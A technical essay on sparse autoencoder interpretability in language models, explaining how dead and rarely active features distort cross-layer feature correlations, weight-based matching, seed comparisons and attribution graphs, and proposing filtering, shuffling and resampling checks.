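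With a dead feature, some of these fractions become 0/0:

| Dead feature | Pearson | Jaccard | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $u$ | 0/0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0 |
| Only $d$ | 0/0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Both | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

The zeros in this table are misleading. If $d$ is dead, its sufficiency score of 0 looks the same as the score of two live features that are never active together, but it contains no information about the model. Replacing the undefined values with zeros would make this worse, but leaving them in place can also cause errors. Balcells and colleagues set all scores below 0.1 to zero. In most programming languages, an undefined value is neither below nor above 0.1, so a rule like this leaves it unchanged, and any sum that includes it is also undefined. It's safer to list the dead features first and leave them out of the comparison.

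The 20% rule can count a dead feature as active on every token. The feature's maximum activation is zero, so its threshold is also zero, and every activation passes if the code tests for *at least* that value. A dead upstream feature would then have a necessity of 1 with every live feature in the next layer. Balcells and colleagues describe dividing each activation by the maximum first. For a dead feature, this gives an undefined value, which normally fails the test.

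They interpret an undefined correlation to mean that the two features were never active together. But by the usual formula, two live features that are never active together have a correlation slightly below zero, and the correlation is undefined only if one of them never varies. The undefined entries therefore probably mark dead features. There could be many of them in the early layers. By Bloom's counts, 20% of features at layer 0 and about 17% at layer 1 are dead, so about a third of the pairs between these layers would have undefined correlations.

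### Connections that rest on one token

Most pairs of live features also provide little data. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs had ten or fewer joint activations in a sample of 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, this fell to 86%. Only about 2.6% of the pairs between these two layers include a dead feature, so nearly all of these low counts come from ordinary sparsity.

Even so, the average pair has about 24 joint activations over 10 million tokens. About 33 features are active per token at layer 4 and 44 at layer 5, so each token produces around 1,450 joint activations across all pairs. This estimate counts any non-zero activation and assumes that the features are as active on the Pile as on Bloom's text. A minority of frequent features must account for most of the joint activations. Two common features can easily be active together dozens of times by chance, so a high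 count alone isn't evidence of a connection either.

Rare features cause the more serious error. Suppose $u$ is active on a single token in the whole sample, with value $a$, and $d$ is active only on the same token, with value $b$. Over $N$ tokens their means are $a/N$ and $b/N$, and the correlation is

$$r = \frac{ab\,(1-1/N)}{a\sqrt{1-1/N}\;\cdot\; b\sqrt{1-1/N}} = 1 .$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ cancel out. If both activations pass the 20% rule, the other three measures are also 1. A pair that is active together on 10,000 tokens and never separately gets the same scores.

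If 1,000 features in each of two layers activated once each, on random tokens out of 10 million, the expected number of cross-layer pairs activating on the same token would be only $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 / 10{,}000{,}000 = 0.1$. Real activations aren't spread that evenly. An odd token, like the one that activated most of Nanda's ultra-low-frequency cluster, would create a million perfect connections if it were the only token to activate 1,000 features in each layer.

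Features that fire more often can also have a misleadingly high correlation. Suppose $u$ and $d$ each have an activation of 100 on one shared token, and activations of 1 on 100 other tokens that they don't share. Their correlation is about $10{,}000/10{,}100 = 0.99$, although only one of them is active on 200 of the 201 tokens where either is. The 20% rule doesn't help, because it discards all the activations of 1 and keeps only those on the shared token.

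Necessity and sufficiency can produce false connections even more easily, because only one of the two features has to be rare. If $d$ is active on a single token, every upstream feature active on that token has a necessity of 1. Balcells and colleagues used high necessity to look for features that behave like a logical AND. For example, they connect a layer-2 feature for Estonia to two layer-1 features, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. The necessity scores in such examples were at least 0.999. Establishing a necessity of 0.999 takes about 3,000 activations of $d$ without an exception, by the same $3/n$ rule that limits a silent feature's frequency. Ten activations without an exception are compatible with a true necessity of about 0.7.

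(High necessity also covers only half of an AND. It means that both upstream features are active whenever $d$ is. One would still have to check that $d$ is active whenever both of them are.)

To find out whether 10 million tokens were enough, Balcells and colleagues recomputed the correlations with 100 million. The scores changed by 0.00019 on average. This average can hide large changes in the strong connections, because it covers hundreds of millions of pairs, nearly all with scores close to zero. If every feature in a layer had one perfect connection and lost it completely, the average would change by only about 0.00004. The number of pairs above 0.95 in the smaller sample that stayed above it in the larger one would be more informative.

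### Features that seem to appear and disappear

The scores also show how much of one layer's dictionary carries over to the next. Balcells and colleagues say a feature is "passed through" if at least one feature in the next layer has a correlation of 0.95 or more with it. Otherwise it "disappears". A feature "appears" if no feature in the previous layer correlates with it that strongly. For example, they followed one feature for panic and fear from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at every step. But over half of all features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in the later layers this rose to 80%.

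Dead features can produce such numbers without any change in the model. Take two layers that represent exactly the same concepts, each with a dictionary of 1,000 features. Layer A has 900 live features and layer B only 300. If each feature can have only one partner, there are at most 300 matches. Even in this best case, the counts look dramatic:

| Features counted | Disappear after A | Appear in B |
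|---|---|---|
| Live features only | 600 of 900 (67%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| All features | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

If we count all features, the model seems to have replaced most of its concepts between the two layers. Leaving out the dead features corrects the second column but hardly changes the first, because 600 live features in A have no live counterpart in B. If A has $L_A$ live features and B has a smaller number, $L_B$, at least a fraction $1 - L_B/L_A$ of A's live features will seem to disappear. The actual fraction can be higher, because the two dictionaries may have lost different concepts.

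Balcells and colleagues didn't require one-to-one matches, so several features in A could share a partner in B. At a threshold of 0.95, however, any two features that share a partner must have a correlation of at least $2 \times 0.95^2 - 1 = 0.805$ with each other. Only near-duplicates can meet this condition, so the limit still roughly holds unless A's dictionary contains many of them.

### Do dead features explain the result for GPT-2?

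Dead features could explain much of the reported disappearance of features in the early layers. Balcells and colleagues excluded undefined values from their histograms of scores, but they don't mention excluding dead features from their counts of features that appear and disappear. If they didn't, the 20% of layer 0's features that are dead were counted as disappearing. In addition, 17% of layer 1's features are dead, and each of these could leave a live feature at layer 0 without a partner. If the two layers otherwise held the same concepts, dead features would therefore account for between 20% and 37% of layer 0's dictionary, depending on whether the two dictionaries lost the same concepts. This is a large part, but not all, of the "over half" reported to disappear.

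Dead features can't explain the rise to 80% in the later layers. Bloom's dictionaries have none from layer 6 on, so dead features don't limit matches where the reported share of features without a partner is highest. Excluding them would make the trend steeper. If 55% of an early dictionary had no partner and 20% of it was dead, only 35 of every 80 live features, or 44%, would lack a partner, while the later figure would stay at 80%.

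Bloom trained his dictionaries on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so some features that are live there may be silent on the Pile. This could explain the 80% only if a large share of the later features were silent, which seems unlikely. Counting the live features on the same 10 million tokens would show whether it does.

Balcells and colleagues tested a related explanation, that a concept is still present in the next layer but that layer's dictionary has no feature for it. The concept should then appear in the next layer's reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat x$. For upstream features without good partners, they measured how much of this error lay along each feature's decoder direction, $v_u \cdot e$, on the tokens where the feature was active. Under this explanation, $v_u \cdot e$ should grow with the feature's activation. They found no sign of such growth, and suggest that the features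 no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merge with others.

This is decent evidence against dead features as the main cause, because a concept whose feature had died in the next dictionary should have left this kind of error. But the concepts may still be present. If several other features reconstruct a concept together, little of it remains in the error, even though it is fully present in the activation. Also measuring $v_u \cdot x$ would distinguish these concepts from ones that are gone, at least when a concept keeps the same direction. The test also covered only features whose necessity was below 0.4 with every feature in the next layer. Features whose best correlation was 0.9 also counted as disappearing, and many of those probably weren't tested.

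The threshold may explain some of the losses. An experimenter chose it by looking at pairs of features with descriptions written by GPT-3.5 and judging whether they meant the same thing. These descriptions are often wrong. For example, two features for the word "pad" had a correlation of 0.99, but GPT-3.5 described one as about cushioning and the other as about flat surfaces. Such mistakes make equivalent features look different, which raises the threshold and makes more features seem to disappear.

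The dictionaries are also less complete from layer 6 on, where they explain 91% to 94% of the variance, compared with 95% to 99% in earlier layers. Even two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different random seeds wouldn't learn exactly the same features, and nobody can tell how much of the 80% comes from the model without knowing how much two such dictionaries differ. For example, if 60% of the features in one dictionary for a late layer had no partner at 0.95 in another dictionary for the same layer, most of the apparent change between layers would come from the autoencoders.

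### Learning the connections with a linear map

Correlation looks at one pair at a time, but a feature may depend on several earlier ones. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman (2023), in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, trained a matrix $W$ to predict all the features after an MLP from the features before it, in Pythia-70M:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert z^{\text{out}} - W z^{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0008 .$$

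The L1 penalty makes each output feature depend on only a few inputs. One output feature in layer 1 was about 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one for "young". Another was 0.68 times a feature for words like "said", minus 0.21 times a feature for the same words shortly after a quotation, so it responds to "said" when no quotation comes before it.

An MLP isn't linear, so Riggs and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network on the same task, without the penalty, and compared the errors feature by feature. They counted an output feature as linear if the linear map's error was less than 0.001 higher than the nonlinear network's. By this test, 78% of the features in layer 1 were linear, and 96% to 99.1% in layers 2 to 5.

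Dead features pass this test automatically. Their activation is always zero, and a row of zeros in $W$ predicts that perfectly. If a share $s$ of all features passes and a share $\delta$ is dead, the share among live features is only

$$\frac{s-\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

If dead features count as passing, a layer with 78% passing and 30% dead would have only 69% of its live features passing. Riggs and colleagues don't report how many features are dead in the MLP dictionaries, and they don't describe filtering them out. They mention dead features only once, when they repeat the analysis on attention and advise readers to ignore layer 4 because its features are mostly dead.

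Many rarely active features pass as well. If a feature has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000, predicting zero every time gives a mean squared error of only 0.0001, far below the threshold, even though it misses every activation. The exact cut-off depends on how the errors are scaled. Dividing each feature's error by the feature's variance would solve both problems, because the result is undefined for dead features and a prediction of zero scores badly for rare ones.

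Dead *input* features cause trouble only when there is no penalty. The gradient on $W_{ij}$ is proportional to the input's activation, so for a dead input it is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. Someone reading the matrix could mistake that value for a connection. The penalty removes it, but it also removes real connections from rare inputs. If an input is active with probability $p$, has a mean squared activation of $q$ when active, and is independent of the other inputs, a true positive weight $w$ shrinks to

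$$\hat w = \max\!\left(0,\ w - \frac{\alpha}{2pq}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.0008$ and a true weight of 0.26, an input with activations around 10 keeps a connection only if it is active on more than about one token in 65,000. With activations around 1, it has to be active on more than one in 650. So correlation tends to give rare features too many connections, and a penalised map tends to give them too few. Only more data can settle a disagreement between the two methods about a rare feature.

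### Following features through training

The same matching problem comes up when researchers compare one layer at different points in training. Stecher and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on four layers of each of two Pythia models, at seven checkpoints from random initialisation to the end of training. They paired the live features of consecutive checkpoints one to one to maximise total correlation, accepting only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature without a partner at the previous checkpoint is "born", and one without a partner at the next has "died". A feature can therefore "die" in this sense even if the next checkpoint's dictionary has no dead features.

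They count a feature as live only if it is active on at least 100 of 20,000 tokens, which guards against single-token coincidences. Two unrelated features that just meet this threshold would share only 0.5 active tokens on average, so they have almost no chance of reaching a correlation of 0.5.

At layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of live features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. One-to-one matching allows at most 39 survivors, so at least 573 features, or 94%, had to count as dying, regardless of what happened to the concepts they represented. The layer had none of the 51 long-lived features that Stecher and colleagues describe as the backbone of the model's representations. They also count unusually many deaths in the last phase of training, which they attribute to this layer.

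Poor autoencoder training doesn't seem to have caused the collapse. Ten times as much training data gave 38 live features at the end of training instead of 37. The layer's activations had changed, with their effective rank falling from 84 to 28 and then to 13, and TopK kept selecting from the same few features. The language model kept improving over the same period, so it is hard to believe that it had lost 94% of the concepts in this layer. It had begun to represent them in a way that this kind of autoencoder handles badly.

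Low rank can't be the whole explanation, because layer 11 of the larger model had an effective rank of only 6 and its dictionary still worked. Stecher and colleagues also point to the loss of a few dimensions with very large values, and to a shift of the remaining variance towards the directions the model uses to predict the next token. They don't report γ. Their encoder doesn't subtract the shared bias, so a large mean activation could also cause the same features to be selected on every token. Centering the activations at this layer and repeating the count would be an easy way to test this.

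Training a new dictionary at every checkpoint adds noise, since some features would lack a partner even if the model hadn't changed. Stecher and colleagues repeated the work with other random seeds and found similar numbers of long-lived features, but this doesn't show that they were the same features. An earlier method, SAE-Track (*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, 2024), avoids the matching step by training a continuing series of dictionaries in which each feature keeps its index. According to Stecher and colleagues, each dictionary inherits its starting weights from the one before. This makes a feature easy to follow, but the next dictionary would probably inherit a dead feature's useless weights too. Some features also change meaning during training while keeping the same index.

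### Filtering, shuffling and repeating

The first fix is to count activations in both layers on the same tokens used for the connection scores. Dead features should then be left out of the scores and percentages, and any claim about features appearing or disappearing should include the number of live features in each layer. With 900 and 300 live features, a reader can see that the loss must be at least 67%.

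The second is a minimum number of activations. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations from fewer than about ten joint activations may be spurious. Necessity requires a higher minimum. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting a value above 0.95 takes about 60 activations of the downstream feature without an exception. It's best to count only activations above 20% of the feature's maximum, so that a feature with one huge activation and a hundred tiny ones doesn't pass. Features below the minimum belong in a separate category, "too rare to test". If they were called unconnected, many of them would seem to disappear, which was the original problem.

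Shuffled data shows how many connections would arise by chance. The idea is to shuffle each feature's activations across tokens separately, which keeps its frequency but breaks any relation to other features, and then run the whole analysis again. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* does this for features within a single layer of Gemma 2 27B. It predicts each feature from the others with a penalised linear model, repeats this on 30 random samples, and compares the connections with those from shuffled copies:

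| Connection found in at least | Real data | Expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 |
| 5 samples | 15,165 | 1 |

About 96% of the connections found at least once could be due to chance. Requiring a connection to appear in a second sample reduces this to about 3.5%. The author calls the work a proof of concept and used only one shuffled copy per sample, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is far too large for the imprecision to matter.

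The minimum count is still needed when comparing against shuffled data. Two features that are each active once have only a one in 10 million chance of being active on the same token after shuffling, so a single odd token they share looks like overwhelming evidence. Repeating the analysis on separate documents catches this, because the token is unlikely to turn up again. Ordinary shuffling also breaks up documents. Two features that are both common in legal contracts will be active together more often than in the shuffled data, even if they respond to unrelated words. Swapping whole documents, so that each feature keeps its pattern within a document, gives a stricter comparison.

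Stecher and colleagues combine several of these checks for connections between layers. They set the minimum overlap so that shuffled data would give at most about ten false connections, and they keep a connection only if it survives in at least 80% of 30 random resamples. They also require a "lift" above 2, meaning that the two features should be active together more than twice as often as chance predicts. The usual formula for lift is

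$$\text{lift} = \frac{n_{ud}/N}{(n_u/N)(n_d/N)} .$$

Their published formula has $n_{ud}/n_d$ in the numerator, which makes the result too large by a factor of $N/n_d$. If the downstream feature is active on 1% of tokens, even an unrelated pair would score about 100 and pass. This may only be an error in the text, but readers should use the standard formula instead.

Lift also needs a minimum count, because it reaches its highest possible value, $N$, when two features are each active only once, on the same token.

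## Matching features by their weights

Researchers can also look for connections without any text, by comparing the weights of two dictionaries. This takes much less compute than collecting activations on millions of tokens, but it makes dead features harder to notice. Correlating activations with a dead feature gives 0/0, which makes the problem visible. But a dead feature's weights are ordinary numbers, so weight matching pairs it with another feature and produces a similarity score, as it would for any live feature.

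### Tracing a feature back through the layers

Because every block adds its output to the same residual stream, directions from different layers and sites are comparable. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, use this to trace where a feature comes from. They take its decoder direction $v$ in the residual stream after some layer and compute

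$$s^{(P)} = \max_j\; v\cdot v^{(P)}_j ,$$

where $P$ is the previous layer's residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output. All directions have length 1, so the product is the cosine similarity. If only the previous residual stream scores high, the feature probably already existed. If only the MLP or attention output does, that block probably created it, and if both do, the block probably modified an existing feature.

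Repeating this layer by layer gives a graph of the feature's history. One graph for Gemma 2 2B traces a particle-physics feature back from layer 24. At layer 7, the best match in the previous residual stream scores 0.30 and the best match in the MLP output scores 0.82, so the MLP probably changed the feature there. For their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues drop matches below 0.5 in the residual stream and below 0.15 in the other two sites.

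Because several features can share a partner under this method, a dead feature in the earlier dictionary harms the match for $v$ only if it is closer to $v$ than every live feature is. This is most likely when $v$ has no real counterpart. If 35% of the earlier dictionary is dead and all its directions are equally unrelated to $v$, there is a 35% chance that the best match is dead.

### One partner for every feature

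Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match features one to one. They look for the permutation $\pi$ that makes the decoder directions of layers A and B as similar as possible:

$$\min_\pi \sum_i \big\lVert v^A_i - v^B_{\pi(i)}\big\rVert^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_\pi \sum_i v^A_i\cdot v^B_{\pi(i)} .$$

The two forms are equivalent because the lengths of the vectors don't depend on the pairing. Standard algorithms, such as the Hungarian algorithm, find the optimal pairing. Balagansky and colleagues mostly also included the encoder weights and biases in the sum, but found that the decoder weights alone work about equally well.

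Their dictionaries use JumpReLU, so they first fold each feature's threshold $\theta_i$ into its weights. They divide the encoder direction and bias by $\theta_i$, multiply the decoder direction by $\theta_i$ and set the threshold to 1. The autoencoder's output stays the same, but the decoder directions now reflect the scale of the activations, which grows with depth. For unit decoder directions, the quantity to maximise becomes

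$$\sum_i \theta^A_i\,\theta^B_{\pi(i)}\,\cos\!\big(v^A_i, v^B_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

so features with high thresholds count for more. A dead feature with a high threshold can therefore influence the pairing more than a live feature with a low one.

Balagansky and colleagues asked a language model to compare written descriptions of the matched features in Gemma 2. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, but the share rose after layer 10. They attribute the early mismatches mainly to large differences in how many features the dictionaries activate per token. Dead features, which they don't mention, could also have contributed.

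### How similar random directions are

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The highest cosine between one random direction and $n$ others is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} .$$

For a dictionary of 24,576 features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the formula gives 0.16, which is slightly too high; the average best match is closer to 0.15. A dead feature that points in a random direction will have a best match with about this cosine in any layer, so only a cosine well above it is evidence of a connection.

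How well a random direction matches its closest feature by chance depends on the model. For Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, the average best match is only about 0.08. Almost no random direction in that model would reach the 0.15 cut-off used by Laptev and colleagues, but about a third would in the GPT-2 example.

The floor is also higher if both dictionaries concentrate their directions in the same part of the space. If 24,576 features were spread over the same 100 dimensions, unrelated directions would have best matches of about 0.4. A practical way to estimate the floor is to draw random directions with the same covariance as one layer's live decoder directions, then match them to the other layer.

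### Where a dead feature's direction comes from

A feature that was dead from the start, and that no auxiliary loss ever trained, keeps the decoder direction it was initialized with. Such features can match almost perfectly between two dictionaries initialized with the same seed, but with different seeds they usually match only about as well as random directions would.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the Google DeepMind interpretability team told them every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think the positive Gemma results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on the shared seed. If feature 500 starts with the same direction in two layers and dies in both before learning anything, the two copies have a cosine similarity near 1 and look like a concept that the model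 carries forward unchanged.

Most of the dictionary can't consist of such pairs, because Balagansky and colleagues found large errors when they compared features with the same index without permuting them. A minority could still have gone unnoticed. Counting the matched pairs in which both features have the same index would be an easy test, since a random permutation would produce only about one in the entire dictionary. Live features can also keep their index, so the test would also have to check which of these pairs are dead.

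AuxK, the auxiliary loss for dead features, moves their decoder directions towards the current reconstruction error. If neighbouring layers have similar reconstruction errors, their dead features may move in similar directions and have cosine similarities far above those of random directions. A feature that learned a concept before dying may also keep a meaningful direction and match a live feature in the next layer. A cosine cut-off therefore removes mainly the dead features whose directions never moved.

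Comparing each dead feature's decoder direction with its saved initial direction shows which kind it is. A cosine near 1 means the direction hardly moved. A lower cosine means AuxK or ordinary training changed it, and a log of when the feature was active can help show which.

### What dead features do to the matches

Dead features can make two layers look less similar even if every live match stays the same. Suppose two dictionaries have 1,000 features each. If 700 live pairs match at 0.8 and 300 dead pairs at 0.1, the average is

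$$0.7\times0.8 + 0.3\times0.1 = 0.59 .$$

The average similarity for the live pairs alone is 0.8. Including dead features lowers the average. A researcher who compares the lower figure with 0.8 from another pair of layers, where no features are dead, might conclude that the model changes its concepts more between the layers with dead features.

One-to-one matching also pairs some live features with dead ones if the layers have different numbers of live features. If two dictionaries of 1,000 features have 900 and 700 live features, at least 200 live features must be matched to dead ones. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't have a one-to-one match, but their objective still assigns one to every feature.

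A dead feature can even take the partner of a live one. Suppose layer A has a live feature and a dead one, layer B has two live features, and these are the cosines:

| Layer A | Feature 1 in layer B | Feature 2 in layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Live feature | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Dead feature | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The live feature is closest to feature 1, but pairing them leaves the dead feature with feature 2, for a total similarity of 0.90. The other pairing gives $0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05$, so the algorithm matches the dead feature to feature 1 and the live feature to feature 2. Dead features near the random floor can cause such a swap only when the live feature's two options are almost equally good. Dead features that AuxK has moved can cause one more easily.

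### Rare features that share an encoder direction

Rarely active features can cause the opposite error, a strong match between features that have little in common. The features in Nanda's ultra-low-frequency cluster share an encoder direction, which reappeared when an autoencoder was trained with another seed. Matching encoder directions would therefore connect thousands of these features at cosines above 0.9. Matching decoder directions avoids this error because those in the cluster look random. Anthropic found that the more frequent features also put similar weight on the same weakly active neurons, which would raise encoder similarities across the whole dictionary.

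For dictionaries trained on MLP neurons, the risk is greatest when comparing seeds or checkpoints of the same layer. The shared direction depends on which neurons are weakly active, and neuron 12 in one layer has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the next. But in the residual stream, a few large, steady dimensions that persist from layer to layer might have a similar effect. Balagansky and colleagues found that matching by encoder alone worked poorly between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2, but they did not determine why.

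Paulo and Belrose guard against this error, probably unintentionally. They match encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The features in Nanda's cluster would fail on the decoder side. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how often the two matchings agree and proves that they converge under certain assumptions. One assumption is that different features are clearly separated, which is barely true in such a cluster.

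### Two dictionaries for the same layer

Comparing autoencoders trained from two different seeds gives a baseline for comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

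The paper doesn't mention dead features. If 20% of the Pythia features had been dead and none of those counted as shared, the shared fraction of live features would be $42/80$, or about 53%. But several findings suggest that dead features aren't the main reason for the low overlap. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its assigned partner, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A random direction would usually have a closer match than that in a dictionary of this size, so a poor match doesn't prove that a feature is dead.

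Raising $k$ also reduced the overlap. A larger $k$ usually leaves fewer features dead, so we would expect the overlap to rise if dead features were the main cause of low overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initialization. They call a feature unstable if at most 5% of the other runs contain a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's own is at least 0.7. About 10% of features were unstable at $k = 64$. They trained with AuxK. They don't describe removing dead features before matching, though they excluded features that never activated from one later analysis of token diversity.

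Most of this instability probably comes from live features too. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The unstable features' decoder directions had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the dimension, while a group of that size left at random initialization would have about 80% or more. AuxK could have moved some dead features into a smaller region, so the low rank doesn't rule them out completely.

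Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs span roughly the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. They reproduced this on artificial data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 that shared a two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably but divided up the plane differently each time. A live feature with no match in the other dictionary may therefore represent something that dictionary covers with a different set of features.

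Their results also provide a baseline for the GPT-2 dictionaries that Balcells and colleagues compared across layers. Those dictionaries used an L1 penalty, which gives much more stable features than TopK. In Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 dictionaries, 76% to 81% of features reappeared in nearly every other run. Differences between seeds are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 80% of late-layer features that appeared or disappeared. The comparison is only rough, because a decoder cosine of 0.7 is an easier test than a correlation of 0.95.

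In both seed studies, one-to-one matching gave similar results to taking the nearest feature. Two dictionaries trained on the same layer with the same settings probably have similar numbers of live features, so one-to-one matching pairs few live features with dead ones. Between different layers, the numbers of live features can differ widely, and one-to-one matching can then pair many live features with dead ones.

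### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoid matching by training a single autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer. Each layer's activation vector is a separate training example. Feature 500 then has the same weights everywhere, and finding its connections across layers only requires recording where it is active. They summarise this as the share of its total activation that occurs in each layer:

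$$p_i(\ell) = \frac{\sum_t z_i(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}\sum_t z_i(x_{t,\ell'})} .$$

This removes false matches between dead features, but features can still be dead at individual layers. Lawson and colleagues count a feature as dead only if it has been silent at every layer for 10 million tokens. A feature active only at layer 5 therefore counts as live, even though it is silent at every other layer. A dictionary could have no dead features overall and still have a layer where most features never activate.

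Features that are active at one layer are often inactive at others, at least over short texts. Across a billion tokens, many features in the autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M were active at several layers, but on a single prompt most were active at only one. When a feature is active at layer 3 but inactive at layer 4, the model may have stopped representing that concept, or the concept's direction may have changed slightly, so that another feature now ranks higher.

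A large mean activation could have the same effect, because one shared bias can't match every layer's average. Some features may therefore be unable to activate at the layers whose averages are furthest from the bias. Subtracting each layer's average before training would prevent this. In any case, silent features have to be counted separately for each layer.

### Removing, rejecting and checking

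With separate dictionaries, dead features need to be removed before one-to-one matching, because otherwise they may be matched to features that would have been paired with live ones. Counting activations to find them requires text, which matching by weights alone does not, but it still takes far less compute than calculating correlations for every pair.

The matching should also allow live features to remain unmatched. One simple way is to choose a minimum cosine $\tau$ above the random floor and give each pair of live features the score

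$$\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(v^A_i, v^B_j) - \tau\big).$$

The usual algorithm can then maximise the total score, even if the two layers have different numbers of live features. Any pair that scores zero counts as unmatched. Balagansky and colleagues tried a related filter that keeps only the matches with errors below a chosen quantile. But this filter keeps the same share of pairs in every layer, however well they match, so it can keep dead pairs in one layer and reject good matches in another.

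The remaining matches need a check on real activations, because two features can have the same decoder direction but respond to different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) showed this on vision models by copying a dictionary and shuffling its encoder directions among the features. Every decoder direction still had a perfect match, but removing one matched feature never had nearly the same effect on the model's output as removing the other. With separately trained dictionaries, the effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and width.

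Li also gives a cheaper check that doesn't require running the later layers. It compares what the two features add to the activations:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. If the second feature is dead, $r = 0$ and the error is 1, however well the decoder directions match. If the first is dead, the ratio is undefined. Li tests a feature only if it is active on at least eight images in each of two separate sets, which excludes both dead features and very rare ones.

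A pair passes this check if the error is at most 0.25. Even with the best possible $r$, this requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.8 can't pass. The common cosine cut-off of 0.7 is much looser. Li designed the check for two dictionaries of the same layer. Between layers, where directions can turn and activations can grow, a higher error limit would be reasonable, but a match to a dead feature would still have an error of 1.

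Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder directions are a poor basis for matching features when layers are far apart. They compare the contexts in which two features are most active, weighting each context by the feature's activation there divided by its total activation across those contexts. For a dead feature, these context weights are undefined (0/0), which reveals the problem that matching by decoder weights hides. If a feature has activated only once, that one context gets all the weight, so this method also needs a minimum activation count.

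Laptev and colleagues checked their matches by recording whether a feature's predecessors were active on the same token. They also removed predecessors from the activations to see whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so decoder similarity carries causal information.

The largest group in Gemma consisted of features with no active predecessor, which Laptev and colleagues labelled "From nowhere". They suggest that sporadic activations or matching errors may be responsible. Dead features could also contribute, because a feature whose closest matches are all dead is placed in this group on every token. Repeating the matching without dead features would show how many of these features have a live predecessor.

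## Reading causal graphs when features are dead or merely inactive

Two features can have similar directions, or activate on the same tokens, without either affecting the other. An attribution graph estimates the effects between features on one prompt at a time. Its nodes are mainly the features active on that prompt, and its edges estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the activation of later ones.

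Dead features never appear as nodes in a causal graph. Most live features are also missing from any given graph, because they are inactive on its prompt. A dead feature can leave part of the model's computation unexplained, while an inactive live feature may switch on when someone intervenes on the model, which makes the graph's prediction wrong.

### Nodes, edges and errors

Take sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at two neighbouring layers. Let $s$ be an active feature in the earlier one, with activation $z_s$ and decoder direction $v_s$, and let $t$ be a feature in the later one, with encoder direction $w_t$. Feature $s$ contributes $z_s v_s$ to the residual stream. For small changes, the block between the layers acts roughly like multiplication by a matrix of derivatives, its Jacobian $J$. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

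$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,\big(w_t^\top J\,v_s\big).$$

If $z_s$ is 4 and the derivative in brackets is 0.5, the edge is 2, so feature $s$ adds about 2 to the pre-activation of $t$.

This is only approximate, because the block isn't linear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, remove most of the nonlinearity. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they have on the prompt, and they replace each MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder has a dictionary like a sparse autoencoder's, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the training loss, here with $\hat y$ for the prediction:

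$$\lVert \hat y - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i| .$$

Transcoder features can be dead in the same sense as any others. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, z_{\ell'} .$$

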